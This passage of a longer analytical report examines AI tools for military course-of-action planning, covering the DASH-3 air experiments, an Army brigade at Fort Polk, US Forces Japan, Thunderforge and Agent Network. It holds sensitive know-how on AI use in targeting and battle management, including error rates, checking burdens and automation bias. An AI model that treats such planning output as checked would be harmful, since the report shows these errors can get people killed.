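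Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the percentages are shares of whole plans, the smallest samples that could produce them are 28 viable plans out of 29 for the program and 10 out of 21 for the people. With those samples, the 95 percent confidence intervals would not overlap, running from about 82 to almost 100 percent for the program and from about 26 to 70 percent for the people. These intervals assume that the plans are independent, and they are probably too narrow if one program wrote many of the plans for the same few problems.

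The conditions are a bigger difficulty. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organizers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and gave them one hour to solve problems that involved several services. Most had experience only in air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had never worked with electronic warfare. The operators were also used to classified networks and real performance data, but here they had unclassified approximations. The organizers imposed the time pressure to make the setting realistic.

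The scenario was new to both the crews and the programs, and both received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with contents ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating a given target. People forgot or misremembered some of it when they had to plan, while the best programs retained all of it. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to people's difficulty remembering unfamiliar tables. A crew would need to do this less in its usual job, and a good reference tool could partly make up for the difficulty.

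The company behind the winning program had also prepared the material with particular care. By Ohlund's account it had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The time of under a minute doesn't include this work, much as the estimate for CADET didn't include the time for entering the sketch. The omission matters more for the commander's intent than for a table of missile ranges. The table can be prepared once and reused for many problems, but the intent changes with every operation, and someone who understands it has to translate it each time. Giving the human planners the cleaned-up tables as well, or running the program on the original documents, would have been informative.

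Weather, the source of Claude's example after DASH-2, remained a weak point of the test. The simulation could not fully include it, so the staff introduced effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand, a method known as white carding. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the experiment, called it a key focus. Either way, closing an airfield does not test whether a program accounts for cloud blocking an infrared sensor. Ohlund also reported that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. But a program can leave out the weather without inventing anything, so the absence of hallucinations offers little reassurance about the kind of error Claude described.

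Even with these caveats, DASH-3 is the strongest public evidence that software can generate courses of action better than human planners on a bounded task. The trials of FOX-GA and CADET had not tested this. In DASH-3, the machines and serving operators worked on the same problems from the same briefing, and the best machine beat the operators by a wide margin on both speed and quality. Better-prepared people would probably have narrowed the gap in quality, but it is hard to see how they could have matched the machine's speed.

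The result applies only to tasks with clear limits, known data and a short deadline. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### How long ten options take to review

Claude concluded from DASH-2 that, for the foreseeable future, a human would have to check the options. The DASH-3 figures give an idea of what this checking involves.

Suppose that each option has a 97 percent chance of being viable and that errors are independent. The chance that all ten options in a set are viable is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times:

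1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26

About one AI-generated set in four contains at least one bad option. People did much worse in the experiment. Only 48 percent of their options were good, so a set of three would contain a bad one about 89 percent of the time.

In practice, errors are often not independent because they have a common cause. A program that ignores cloud cover will ignore it in every option that uses an infrared weapon. In the extreme case, where the ten options in a set are either all viable or all faulty, only 3 percent of sets would contain a faulty option, but all ten options in those sets would be faulty. A reviewer who compared the options in such a set would find that they agreed and might take this as a good sign.

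Suppose an officer needs five minutes to review each option properly. The figure is invented, but it is reasonable for a plan with several aircraft, refuelling and jamming. Reviewing ten options would then take 50 minutes. The software generated them in less than one minute, which is under 2 percent of the total time, so making it ten times faster would save the crew less than a minute.

The software saves the crew time only if the crew reviews a small number of options. Using the times Claude gave for DASH-2, three options made by hand take 31 minutes, 16 to produce and 15 to review. Three options from the software take a little over 15 minutes in total. Ten take 50 minutes, so a crew that reviews all ten finishes later than it would have without the software, though considering more options may be worth the extra time.

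High viability is valuable in an emergency even when nobody has time to consider alternatives, because a crew that needs only one workable plan can stop at the first that passes review. If 97 percent of the plans are viable, the crew will usually stop after one review, which takes about five minutes. If only 48 percent are viable, it will need about two reviews on average, or a little over ten minutes.

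With 300 options per problem, as in DASH-2, a full review would take 25 hours, and no one would attempt it. The officer would look at the top of the ranked list, so the program's ranking would determine which options no human ever saw, as FOX-GA's scores did. The officer could instead review every option less carefully, but that makes automation bias more likely.

The reviewers also have to know enough to find the faults. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. He valued the software for suggesting options he would not have considered. But someone who would never have thought of using a satellite for a task is unlikely to notice that the software has chosen the wrong one. The lack of training that limited the human planners in DASH-3 would also make them weaker reviewers of the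 programs' plans.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who is responsible for buying the Air Force's command-and-control systems, argued for narrow uses for a related reason. He explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine that people can check a program's work as long as they still have a fairly good intuition of what the result should look like. The Air Force's longer-term plans could make that condition harder to meet. Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps to create the decision, from one "on the loop", who makes the final choice after the computer has done the recommending, prioritizing and sequencing. The second arrangement saves more labour, but the officer knows less about how the options came about.

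### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes a chain of three programs. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second matched weapons to each recommended action, and the third added the support the attack would need. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the programs, which came from different teams. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the battle managers and helped look for flaws in the programs' reasoning.

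Chaining programs also passes errors from one to the next. If each of the three were right 90 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only 73 percent of the time. An early mistake may also be harder to spot at the end, because the later programs build a well-supported plan around it.

The Air Force has published no viability figures for MASH. Analysts were still working on the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared in July. The most concrete result comes from Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager. With the tool, his team completed five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one a week earlier. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, but it is closer to what a headquarters would gain than the times for software alone, because it covers people and software together.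 In DASH-1, the combined team was likewise about seven times faster, far less than the factor of 120 between eight seconds and 16 minutes.

Another DASH followed in July 2026, with tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the organizers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley reports that software measured each trial in real time and showed the results to operators and companies, but she gives no scores for speed or viability.

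Ohlund wants future experiments to present ambiguous problems in which operators must "weigh trade-offs, and make decisions when there is no perfect answer". The viability measure from DASH-3 would not be enough to grade those decisions, because two plans for the same strike can both be viable when one risks four aircrews and the other risks a nearby village.

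## A US Army brigade that kept AI out of course-of-action development in 2026

In April 2026, the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used language models in most steps of its planning, but its officers developed the courses of action (COAs) themselves. The brigade was at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force known as Geronimo. Unlike the Air Force's DASH participants, who had solved prepared problems in a simulation, the brigade's staff planned operations that its own soldiers then carried out against Geronimo.

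Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), three captains on that staff, describe the planning in *Artificial Staff, Human Command*. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, answered reporters' questions in June, and Wright (2026), an Army public affairs officer, published the transcript as *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

According to Bell, each staff section built its own bot and trained it on Army, joint and division doctrine and the brigade's document formats. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026) reports that the staff fed doctrine into the models, so "trained" probably means they gave documents to existing models. The intelligence section's bot processed about 25,000 reports from drones in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds.

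### Five uses the officers valued

The brigade first used AI at the receipt of mission, when the division's order arrived. A tool listed the tasks the order stated or implied, along with constraints, command relationships and deadlines. The officers had to interpret and confirm the list, but they found this quicker and less prone to error than searching the order by hand.

For mission analysis, a separate tool turned the documents into a structured draft. The staff still judged the assumptions and risks, but the operations officer could go into the briefing with a working document instead of a folder of notes.

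The captains consider the third use the most important. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood at the map and talked through a complicated defence for twenty minutes. He covered terrain, routes, objectives, firing positions and what to do if events changed, while the intelligence and fires officers added details. A program transcribed the conversation, and thirty minutes later a language model had turned the transcript into the first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. The captains argue that planners naturally think aloud and correct themselves, and that the commander's intent often gets lost when someone else has to turn what they said into formal paragraphs.

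Once the staff had settled the scheme of manoeuvre, a tool also drafted warning orders, timelines and first versions of the synchronization products. Staff officers otherwise have to update each of these documents by hand whenever the plan changes. The officers who tried CADET at Fort Leavenworth had asked for help with much the same task.

Finally, the brigade's executive officer, who is second in command, had a tool write hard questions about the plan and took them to the synchronization meeting. One was about the brigade's greatest vulnerability during a forward passage of lines. Another was about what would happen to the artillery plan if the main effort broke through thirty minutes early. The questions could be useful even if the tool couldn't answer them, and a poor one took only a minute of the meeting.

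None of the five uses generates a course of action, although drafting timelines comes close to elaborating one. The captains write that the machine did not invent the tactical concept, which is true of the defence that the plans officer dictated. But a brigade order needs more detail than people mention in a twenty-minute conversation. The model could leave gaps where the speakers omitted something or fill them with plausible details, and only someone who remembered the conversation could tell which details came from the officers.

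### The 23-hour orders and the two times for the warning order

The brigade produced three complete operations orders, each in roughly 23 hours. If a brigade had 72 hours before an operation, that pace would meet the one-third/two-thirds rule with about an hour to spare.

The draft from the transcript was ready at about the thirteenth hour, so people presumably spent most of the remaining ten hours checking, refining and coordinating. Bell said the staff spent a little over four hours on wargaming on average, enough to examine several ways the battle might develop. This time for wargaming may be the most valuable result of the rotation, since many staffs skip wargaming when time is short.

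The two accounts differ on how quickly the brigade could issue a warning order. In their Modern War Institute article, the captains say they published a complete one within an hour of receiving the division's order. Bell told reporters that the brigade could do it in under half an hour. Both can be true, since anything under half an hour is also within an hour, and Bell may have had the fastest case in mind. Still, the difference suggests that people were quoting from memory, and neither account includes a log of the times.

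Bell also said that a brigade at Fort Polk normally publishes its defence order at about the time Geronimo sends out its reconnaissance, and that his brigade's order was ready 72 hours earlier. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* applies the 72 hours to the battalions' plans, which would be a bigger achievement, but the transcript suggests Bell more likely meant the brigade's order. If that order also took 23 hours, the brigade used about a quarter of the available time and left the rest to its battalions. According to Bell, the battalions put in all their planned obstacles, rehearsed, added more obstacles, and held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach the defence with robots.

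This is one unit's report on itself, without a control group. The captains say the pace far exceeded that of most brigade staffs, but they give no figures for other brigades. The brigade also arrived with more than 500 drones, new electronic warfare equipment and a new organization, any of which could have helped the defence hold. Nobody graded the orders against ones a staff had written by hand. One of the captains was the brigade's innovation officer and would naturally want the experiment to succeed. There was also little time for analysis. The article appeared on April 24, and on April 15 the brigade was still rehearsing for an upcoming mission, according to a photo caption by Veasley (2026), *U.S. Army Col. Richard Bell, commander the of 3rd Mobile Brigade*.

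A better comparison would not be hard to arrange, because the training center gives successive brigades similar tasks against the same opponent. Its observers could record when each order went out, and officers who did not know which staffs had used AI could grade the orders.

### The errors the staff caught

The captains report four kinds of error:

- wrong designations for units;
- inverted phase lines, the lines across a map that a headquarters uses to control when units advance;
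- invented names for control measures, the lines, points and areas that coordinate units on the ground;
- calculations of time and distance that were off by 30 to 60 minutes.

They call the danger "hidden confidence" because the model wrote the false statements as fluently as the true ones. An invented control measure is a particular problem because it looks like something that exists elsewhere in the order. A battalion told to halt at a phase line that isn't on any map has to guess or ask where the line is.

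The timing errors are large enough to get people killed. Task Force Arrow needs four hours for its march. If the order allows three hours and fifteen minutes, the artillery may stop suppressing the enemy 45 minutes before the column arrives. The captains say such errors could lead to friendly fire or units failing to meet. Yet these errors are the easiest kind to prevent, because an ordinary program can divide distance by speed. CADET did such calculations around 2000, and a brigade could check every march time in a language model's draft the same way.

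According to the captains, the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as checked. The captains do not say how many errors there were or how long the checking took, and they could not report errors that everyone missed. The brigade could have estimated the number missed by having two people check the same draft separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's errors, so the 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 30. Together the two found 25, leaving about five. The true number missed may be higher, because both checkers are likely to overlook the same well-disguised mistakes.

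Before any headquarters adopts AI tools, the captains want it to decide who validates each kind of document, track versions and keep one authoritative copy. They believe a brigade that used AI without these safeguards would be worse off than one that didn't use AI. This is plausible, but they had no brigade without the safeguards to compare with theirs.

The rotation also did not show how the staff would cope if the tools stopped working. Bell described heavy interference with communications, but Geronimo never found his command posts, which had a satellite link and could plan without interruption. The captains describe the environment for their tools as benign, connected and unclassified. They recommend rehearsing without the tools, because commercial models in distant data centres may be unreachable in a war.

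### Two reasons for keeping generation with people

An army may keep software out of a task because the software does it badly (a capability reason) or because a particular person has to make the decision, however well the software would make it (an authority reason). Better software can remove only the capability reason.

Bell ruled out AI for writing the commander's intent because "that is my responsibility", which is a reason of authority. His reason for not using it to develop courses of action was about capability: "large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space". He added that this work needs skilled staff who understand how the brigade fights.

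His captains mix the two. They write that developing a COA takes tactical imagination, knowledge of doctrine, a feel for terrain and an understanding of the enemy, all of which a machine might acquire. They also mention a sense of acceptable risk, which belongs to the commander. They are firmest about authority, holding that no machine may determine the intent, select the decisive operation (the action that accomplishes the mission), authorize fires, accept risk or sign orders. They say this does not depend on any regulation, because the Army commissions officers to do these things.

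Other senior officers share this view. Major General John Cogbill, who commands the 11th Airborne Division, told a conference in Honolulu in May that AI cannot replace command responsibility or the acceptance of risk (DVIDS, *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*, 2026).

The rotation did not test whether the models could generate good COAs, because the plans officer never asked them for any and built the concepts at the map with Bell and the operations officer. The staff may have tried generating COAs during the year of preparation, but neither Bell nor the captains mention doing so. The Breaking Defense headline that the brigade "found" the tools ill-suited to tactical planning therefore overstates the evidence. The brigade declined to use them for one part of planning and gave reasons. The rest of the Army has not adopted the brigade's rule, and the Army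 Research Laboratory took COA-GPT, which does generate COAs, to a large field experiment three months later.

### Do language models understand space?

Bell's objection matters for a brigade like his because a planner who cannot picture hills, woods and flight paths would make serious mistakes in its operations. In one operation, the brigade landed troops at 14 places at once, supported by 59 aircraft. One of its battalions moved 17 kilometres around Geronimo without being seen. During earlier training at its home base, its attack drones lost their radio link whenever they flew behind a line of trees.

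Some research supports him, although the work closest to military planning is also the weakest evidence. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark based on wargames, starts from the premise that models often misread descriptions of units' relative positions, but the passage making this claim gives no measurements. In *Mil-SCORE* (2026), Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, including Goecks and Waytowich, who built COA-GPT, asked models 60 questions about a training order and its maps. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 58 percent correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 22 percent. But each model was allowed only ten steps to open files and reason, and the newer ones often used them up before reaching an answer. GPT-4o also did better on the hardest questions (75 percent) than on the easiest (40 percent), so the scores reflect how the models used their steps more than how well they understood terrain.

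Three general tests compared models with people. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) used a mental-imagery task. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) covered a broad range of spatial problems, and models trailed people most on those that required taking another viewpoint. *StateSight* (2026) asked models and 30 people to reconstruct spatial layouts in three tasks.

| Test | Model | Model's score | People's score |
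|---|---|---|---|
| *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* | GPT-5.2 | 50% | about 79% |
| *Show, Don't Tell* | GPT-5.4 | 61% | 88% |
| *StateSight*, first task | GPT-5.5 | 59% | 81% |
| *StateSight*, second task | GPT-5.5 | 33% | 69% |
| *StateSight*, third task | GPT-5.5 | 28% | 64% |

People did clearly better than the models in every test. Bell's judgement was therefore reasonable for the models he could have used in April, though "don't really understand" is too strong for systems that solved 28 to 61 percent of the problems.

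Newer models have made it less secure. In *Mine Odyssey*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models in 30 real places that players had rebuilt in Minecraft, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. In each of 180 tasks, the model had to reach between 2 and 12 named destinations in order. It had a first-person view, could consult a map, and had to find its own way around walls and up stairs. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 percent of the tasks, up from 44 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 74 percent, up from 51 percent for Claude Opus 5.

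But progress is uneven. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 72 percent of 500 spatial questions correctly, while the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 74 percent, a difference that could be chance. Astra was right on 93 percent of the questions about relative position but only 27 percent of those about distance. Such a model might correctly place the reserve behind the hill but misjudge how far it has to travel.

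None of these tests required a model to place a brigade's units on real ground against an enemy. One problem in Mine Odyssey, finding the Queen's Bedroom in a copy of the White House, takes persistence and a sense of direction but involves no enemy fire. A planning tool also does not need to rely on the model's own sense of space, because terrain software can calculate slopes, lines of sight and march times for the model to use. Bell's reason is thus a claim about current tools, and a brigade should test it again with each new generation of models, preferably by having officers grade COAs without knowing who or what produced them.

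The brigade did not apply the spatial objection consistently. It let the models draft timelines and question its COAs, and both tasks involve distance and terrain. The difference in risk may justify this, since officers can ignore a foolish question, but a flawed concept affects everything the staff builds on it.

### How much the authority reason excludes

The captains' second reason would still apply if a model understood terrain perfectly, but it justifies less than they suggest. A plans officer also lacks the authority to accept risk on the commander's behalf, yet in many headquarters the plans cell develops the COAs. A captain may propose an attack that only the colonel can approve, so lack of authority alone does not explain why a program may not do the same.

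The captains could reply that proposing and deciding happened together in their brigade. Bell was at the map while the officers developed the concepts, so he was already choosing where to mass his forces and what the reserve should do. If a program had supplied three finished COAs, he would have chosen among them without first making those choices. This is a good argument for involving the commander early, but officers could still ask a program for a fourth option after drawing up three of their own.

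Their recommendation to other units is also less strict than the rest of the article. They would prohibit AI from writing the intent, the decisive operation or anything that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation". Read literally, this would let a machine write the commander's intent as long as an officer checked it, although Bell had ruled that out.

### Coherent plans and unsettled priorities at US Forces Japan

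Planners at the headquarters of US Forces Japan did use language models to generate ideas. Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner there, describes the work in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. The team worked mostly on classified networks with Claude Sonnet, accessed through the military's Maven Smart System, and also tried other models.

The planners were designing a campaign, which is broader and longer than a brigade's defence. They needed to describe the headquarters' purpose, which was difficult because it handles military readiness, relations with an ally, policy and diplomacy at the same time. The models produced one orderly description after another, but each failed in a different place, usually by subordinating one role to another. The planners concluded that no single description would fit, and the commander took their advice to accept three separate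 roles, each with its own missions and priorities.

Denzel concludes that a coherent plan can hide that nobody has decided what matters most. A model asked to balance five objectives will give each a sensible paragraph, and the result looks complete. He has seen staffs accept such recommendations in place of a decision. In his view, better data or prompts cannot solve this, because someone with authority has to set priorities rather than find them in the documents. He wants staffs to show the commander several AI-generated versions and explain where each one fails.

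His warning also applies to the brigade's favourite use. Suppose the plans officer, talking at the map, promises artillery support to two battalions at the same hour. An officer writing the order by hand would probably notice the conflict and ask which battalion has priority. A model could write that the artillery "supports both battalions", and the conflict might go unnoticed until both call for fire.

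Denzel is probably right that a better model could not settle that question, but it might detect it. A program could search every draft for resources that the plan commits twice, as CADET did, and return the conflict to the commander, who has the authority to settle it. Denzel's own team used the models in this way, since the models' failures helped the planners find the decision that the commander had to make.

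His account is also a self-report. He does not compare the models' descriptions with ones people wrote, and he acknowledges that staffs wrote balanced, evasive plans long before AI. But the case shows that a staff can take the commander's authority seriously and still let a machine generate options.

### Where students at the Marine college used the tool

The brigade may have preferred AI in the early steps for a simpler reason than either of the two it gave. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that a few students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had a language model tool in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–2025 academic year. According to surveys and the vendor's usage data, the students used it most in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and less as planning went on.

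Chapa and Cantu think the tool suited mission analysis because planners at that stage are still widening the range of ideas, while later steps narrow it. By that logic, it should also help when planners are developing COAs. But the students worked in small groups and tended to ask each other instead. Many had little experience with such tools and became frustrated when their prompts produced nothing useful. Those who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers, perhaps because they had learned how to prompt it, or because students who got poor answers had given up.

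No rule kept these students from using the tool for COAs, and Chapa and Cantu do not report that the students avoided it because of how it handled terrain. The brigade's officers may likewise have turned to each other at the map partly out of habit. To change this habit, Chapa and Cantu recommend that teams consult the tool at fixed points in the process, including when they compare COAs.

They also found that students used the tool more readily outside their own speciality. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields, and they often found its answers redundant. The students most willing to use the tool were therefore the least able to correct it. At Fort Polk, by contrast, the section chiefs caught the wrong march times and made-up control measures in work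 they knew well.

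## Planning agents in US commands: Thunderforge and Agent Network

The brigade at Fort Polk built its own tools for orders due within a day. The Pentagon is developing planning software for much higher headquarters, the combatant commands, most of which direct all US forces in one region of the world. Thunderforge, which began in March 2025, is meant for long-range plans and wargames. Agent Network, launched in June 2026, starts with quick decisions about targets. Both rely on agents, programs that use AI models to work through a task in several steps, drawing on databases and other software.

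### What Thunderforge is for

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, runs Thunderforge. It gave Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and builds AI applications, the main contract to build a prototype. Defense One (2025) reports that the contract's value was not disclosed. Microsoft contributes a language model, and the defence company Anduril contributes Lattice, which combines data from drones and other sensors. The first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. DIU expects them to use the software to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre, and make strategic assessments.

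Plans at this level take far longer than a brigade's. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) reports that a theatre plan can take up to two years, and that even small changes take months. A tool that only saves a few hours would make little difference, but it could help a great deal if it let planners retest an old plan in the first days of a crisis.

DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that DIU solicited software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft operation plans and orders, wargame COAs automatically, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. It is less clear whether the software should also generate COAs. According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, agents "refine proposed courses of action", so presumably someone has already proposed them. Scale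 AI, however, writes that planners will generate COAs with the system, and that the company is targeting steps like COA development rather than paperwork, which language models already handle.

### From a planner's request to the commander's decision

Scale AI has published the only detailed description of how Thunderforge should work:

1. A planner types a request in ordinary language, for example to test a plan for reinforcing an island.
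2. Agents translate the request into instructions for a simulator. One of the first is SAFE-SiM, a DARPA program that simulates operations from the seabed to space faster than real time.
3. The simulator plays out the plan. It can estimate how well a mission would go and show trade-offs in supplies and in the mix of forces.
4. Agents collect the results, write a report and answer the planner's questions. They can also change some of the inputs and start further runs.
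5. The planners receive a structured set of options and select the ones to put before the commander.
6. The commander decides.

In this sequence the simulation comes before the commander's choice, unlike in the published version of COA-GPT.

At present, specially trained analysts have to operate the simulators, and a run can take days. Scale AI says that staffs often drop this modelling first in a crisis. Under Thunderforge, planners would start the runs themselves. That would remove an obstacle, but planners may not know what a model leaves out, which an analyst would. A planner who asks about a blockade may not realise that the simulator was built to study fuel deliveries, and an agent's fluent report may not mention it.

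A large number of runs does not make up for a poor model either. Suppose a plan succeeds in 70 percent of 1,000 simulated runs. The margin of error from chance is about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000 runs it shrinks to 0.3. But if the simulator assumes half as many enemy missiles as there really are, the true chance of success might be 50 percent, and extra runs will only make the wrong answer look more precise. Scale AI promises "confidence-bound" COAs, and a commander would need to know whether the bounds cover chance variation between runs, errors in the model, or both.

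It is unclear how much of the sequence already works. In January 2026, Scale AI wrote that both commands were testing Thunderforge. That same month, two of its executives still described a central feature in the future tense, writing in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight (Tadross and Jonker, 2026). Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), published in July for European readers, refers to agentic systems "already working in U.S. combatant commands", but describes the planning systems as under development and testing and leaves the operational evidence to later papers. By the company's own account, plans cannot yet update themselves from live sensor data.

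Bob Stephenson, Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, told a reporter that the command would use its Thunderforge work in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy (Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*). He spoke at a Scale AI conference before that phase began, and no results from it appear to be public.

### The 36 percent claim

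Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an eBook about Thunderforge, offers to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%" but cites no study. *Media Monitor* (2026), an October news summary, credits the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", which it does not name, and applies it only to mission analysis. Teams with AI reportedly finished that step 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality.

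The two versions differ a good deal. If a staff spends 10 of its 40 planning hours on mission analysis, cutting that step by 36 percent saves 3.6 hours, or 9 percent of the total. "Faster" is also ambiguous, because a team that does 36 percent more work per hour finishes in only 26 percent less time. And mission analysis comes before COA development, so even a perfect study of it would not show whether agents produce good COAs.

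No published study appears to report this figure, so the number of teams, the tasks and the graders are unknown. The figure should count as a vendor's claim until the research organization or Scale AI releases the study.

The claim seems plausible. In a comparison published in the Small Wars Journal, a human staff took about five hours to complete mission analysis, while AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform took two, including an hour of setup. The agents also wrote clearer and more concise mission statements. The comparison covered only one staff and one set of agents, but the experimenters at least reported what they timed.

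### Agent Network

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads Agent Network with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.) The contractors are Palantir, which built the military's Maven Smart System for combining and analysing battlefield data, and Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates agents. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that CDAO wants to put the agents inside command systems such as Maven.

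The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". The release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Officials also expect the agents to recommend courses of action, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

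The project is at an early stage, although the release describes most of it in the present tense. CDAO plans to build a framework for agents first and to deploy "initial targeting agents" within the first year. The project's stated scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", runs from designing a campaign to carrying out a single strike. Since the initial agents are for targeting, campaign planning, the part closest to Thunderforge, may come later.

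The official descriptions assign the four jobs roughly as follows. They cover each program's purpose but not how well it performs.

| Job | Thunderforge | Agent Network |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Promised by Scale AI; the contract announcement mentions only refining COAs | Yes, options within seconds |
| Elaboration | Yes, draft operation plans and orders | Not described |
| Feasibility check | Yes, through simulation | Not described |
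| Recommendation | Comparison of advantages and risks; Scale AI also promises "optimal" COAs | Yes, according to officials |

It is a concern that no official has said whether Agent Network tests its options for fuel and distance, though it may do so in the seconds it takes to produce them.

Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, doubts that agents can do such work reliably. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) summarises his argument that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each word or part of a word, however hard the question is. Some problems need more operations than the model performs while writing its answer, so its answers to them are unreliable. For instance, twelve ships waiting for one berth can unload in about 479 million orders, and a model can write a sensible-looking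 order without having compared it with many others.

The objection is weaker against an agent that passes the problem to a scheduling program or a simulator. The agent must then describe the problem correctly, and an officer can check that description more easily than 479 million schedules.

Supervision may be harder to fix. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge because many offices are building their own. The brigade at Fort Polk had a bot for each staff section. Agent Network is supposed to offer agents through a common network instead, which could make it easier to record their errors in one place.

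### Palantir's demonstrations

NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, drawing on reporting by Wired, describes one public Palantir demonstration of what such a tool might look like to its user. The software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity. The analyst asks a chatbot which unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion, based on the equipment. The analyst can send a drone for more pictures, then asks for courses of action. The chatbot lists several, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a tactical ground team, and the analyst can send them to a commander for approval. Once a course of action is chosen, the software generates routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam the enemy's communications.

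The chatbot first generates the options and later elaborates the chosen one. These options are kinds of response rather than full COAs, because they omit when the force would act and for what purpose. The wording of the question also affects which options appear. An analyst who asks how to respond to a threat will probably get ways to attack it, and the commander may never see the option of leaving the battalion alone.

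A demonstration does not show that any headquarters plans this way, because the company chooses the scenario and the data, and no real operation depends on the result. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* mentions the reported wartime use of Maven with Anthropic's Claude to suggest targets in Iran. That separate use concerns targets, so it does not show that commanders chose courses of action from a chatbot's list.

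### The case for a smaller staff

*The Machine Staff*, the War on the Rocks article that cites the DASH-3 results, argues that a headquarters might need fewer people if software takes over much of the staff's work. Each section of a staff keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own field, and the sections must reconcile their estimates. This work grows faster than the number of sections, since eight sections form 28 pairs and ten form 45.

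The article proposes cutting the part of the headquarters that produces information, by collecting data and assembling briefings for example, and keeping most of the part that coordinates that information and is responsible for it. Officers would spend less time producing analysis and more time questioning it. A smaller headquarters also needs less equipment, emits fewer radio signals and moves more easily, which helps it survive against an enemy with drones and long-range weapons.

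The manpower saving is likely to come mostly from outside the plans cell. The division plans cell that Harrell describes is already small, so a planning tool would not remove many people from it. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds more promising cases in routine processes. It concludes that decision-support tools could run ammunition resupply and the joint air tasking cycle faster and with fewer people.

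*The Machine Staff* warns that officers may trust polished output that they did not build and cannot easily check. Better models could make this worse, because more persuasive reasoning could make a weak assumption harder to notice. An enemy could exploit that trust with decoys and false signals, without tampering with the software. A staff that stops planning by hand may also be unable to start again when the network fails, and a small staff has fewer people who can replace a lost section chief. The article therefore recommends that the Pentagon test the idea at one headquarters first.

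That is sensible, and the trial should last long enough to show where experienced officers will come from. The article calls for keeping people who can challenge the machine, but many of them learned to do so by producing the estimates and briefings that the machine would now produce.

A headquarters can also lose its software through a commercial dispute. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted use of Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company's products a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued. The planners at US Forces Japan had done most of their work with Claude, and a staff half the size would have had more difficulty working without it.

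### What nobody has published

As of early October 2026, neither programme has published error rates, the share of options that commanders accept, or an independent evaluation. The Department of War promises "rigorous testing" of Agent Network but has released no results. Classified tests may exist. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

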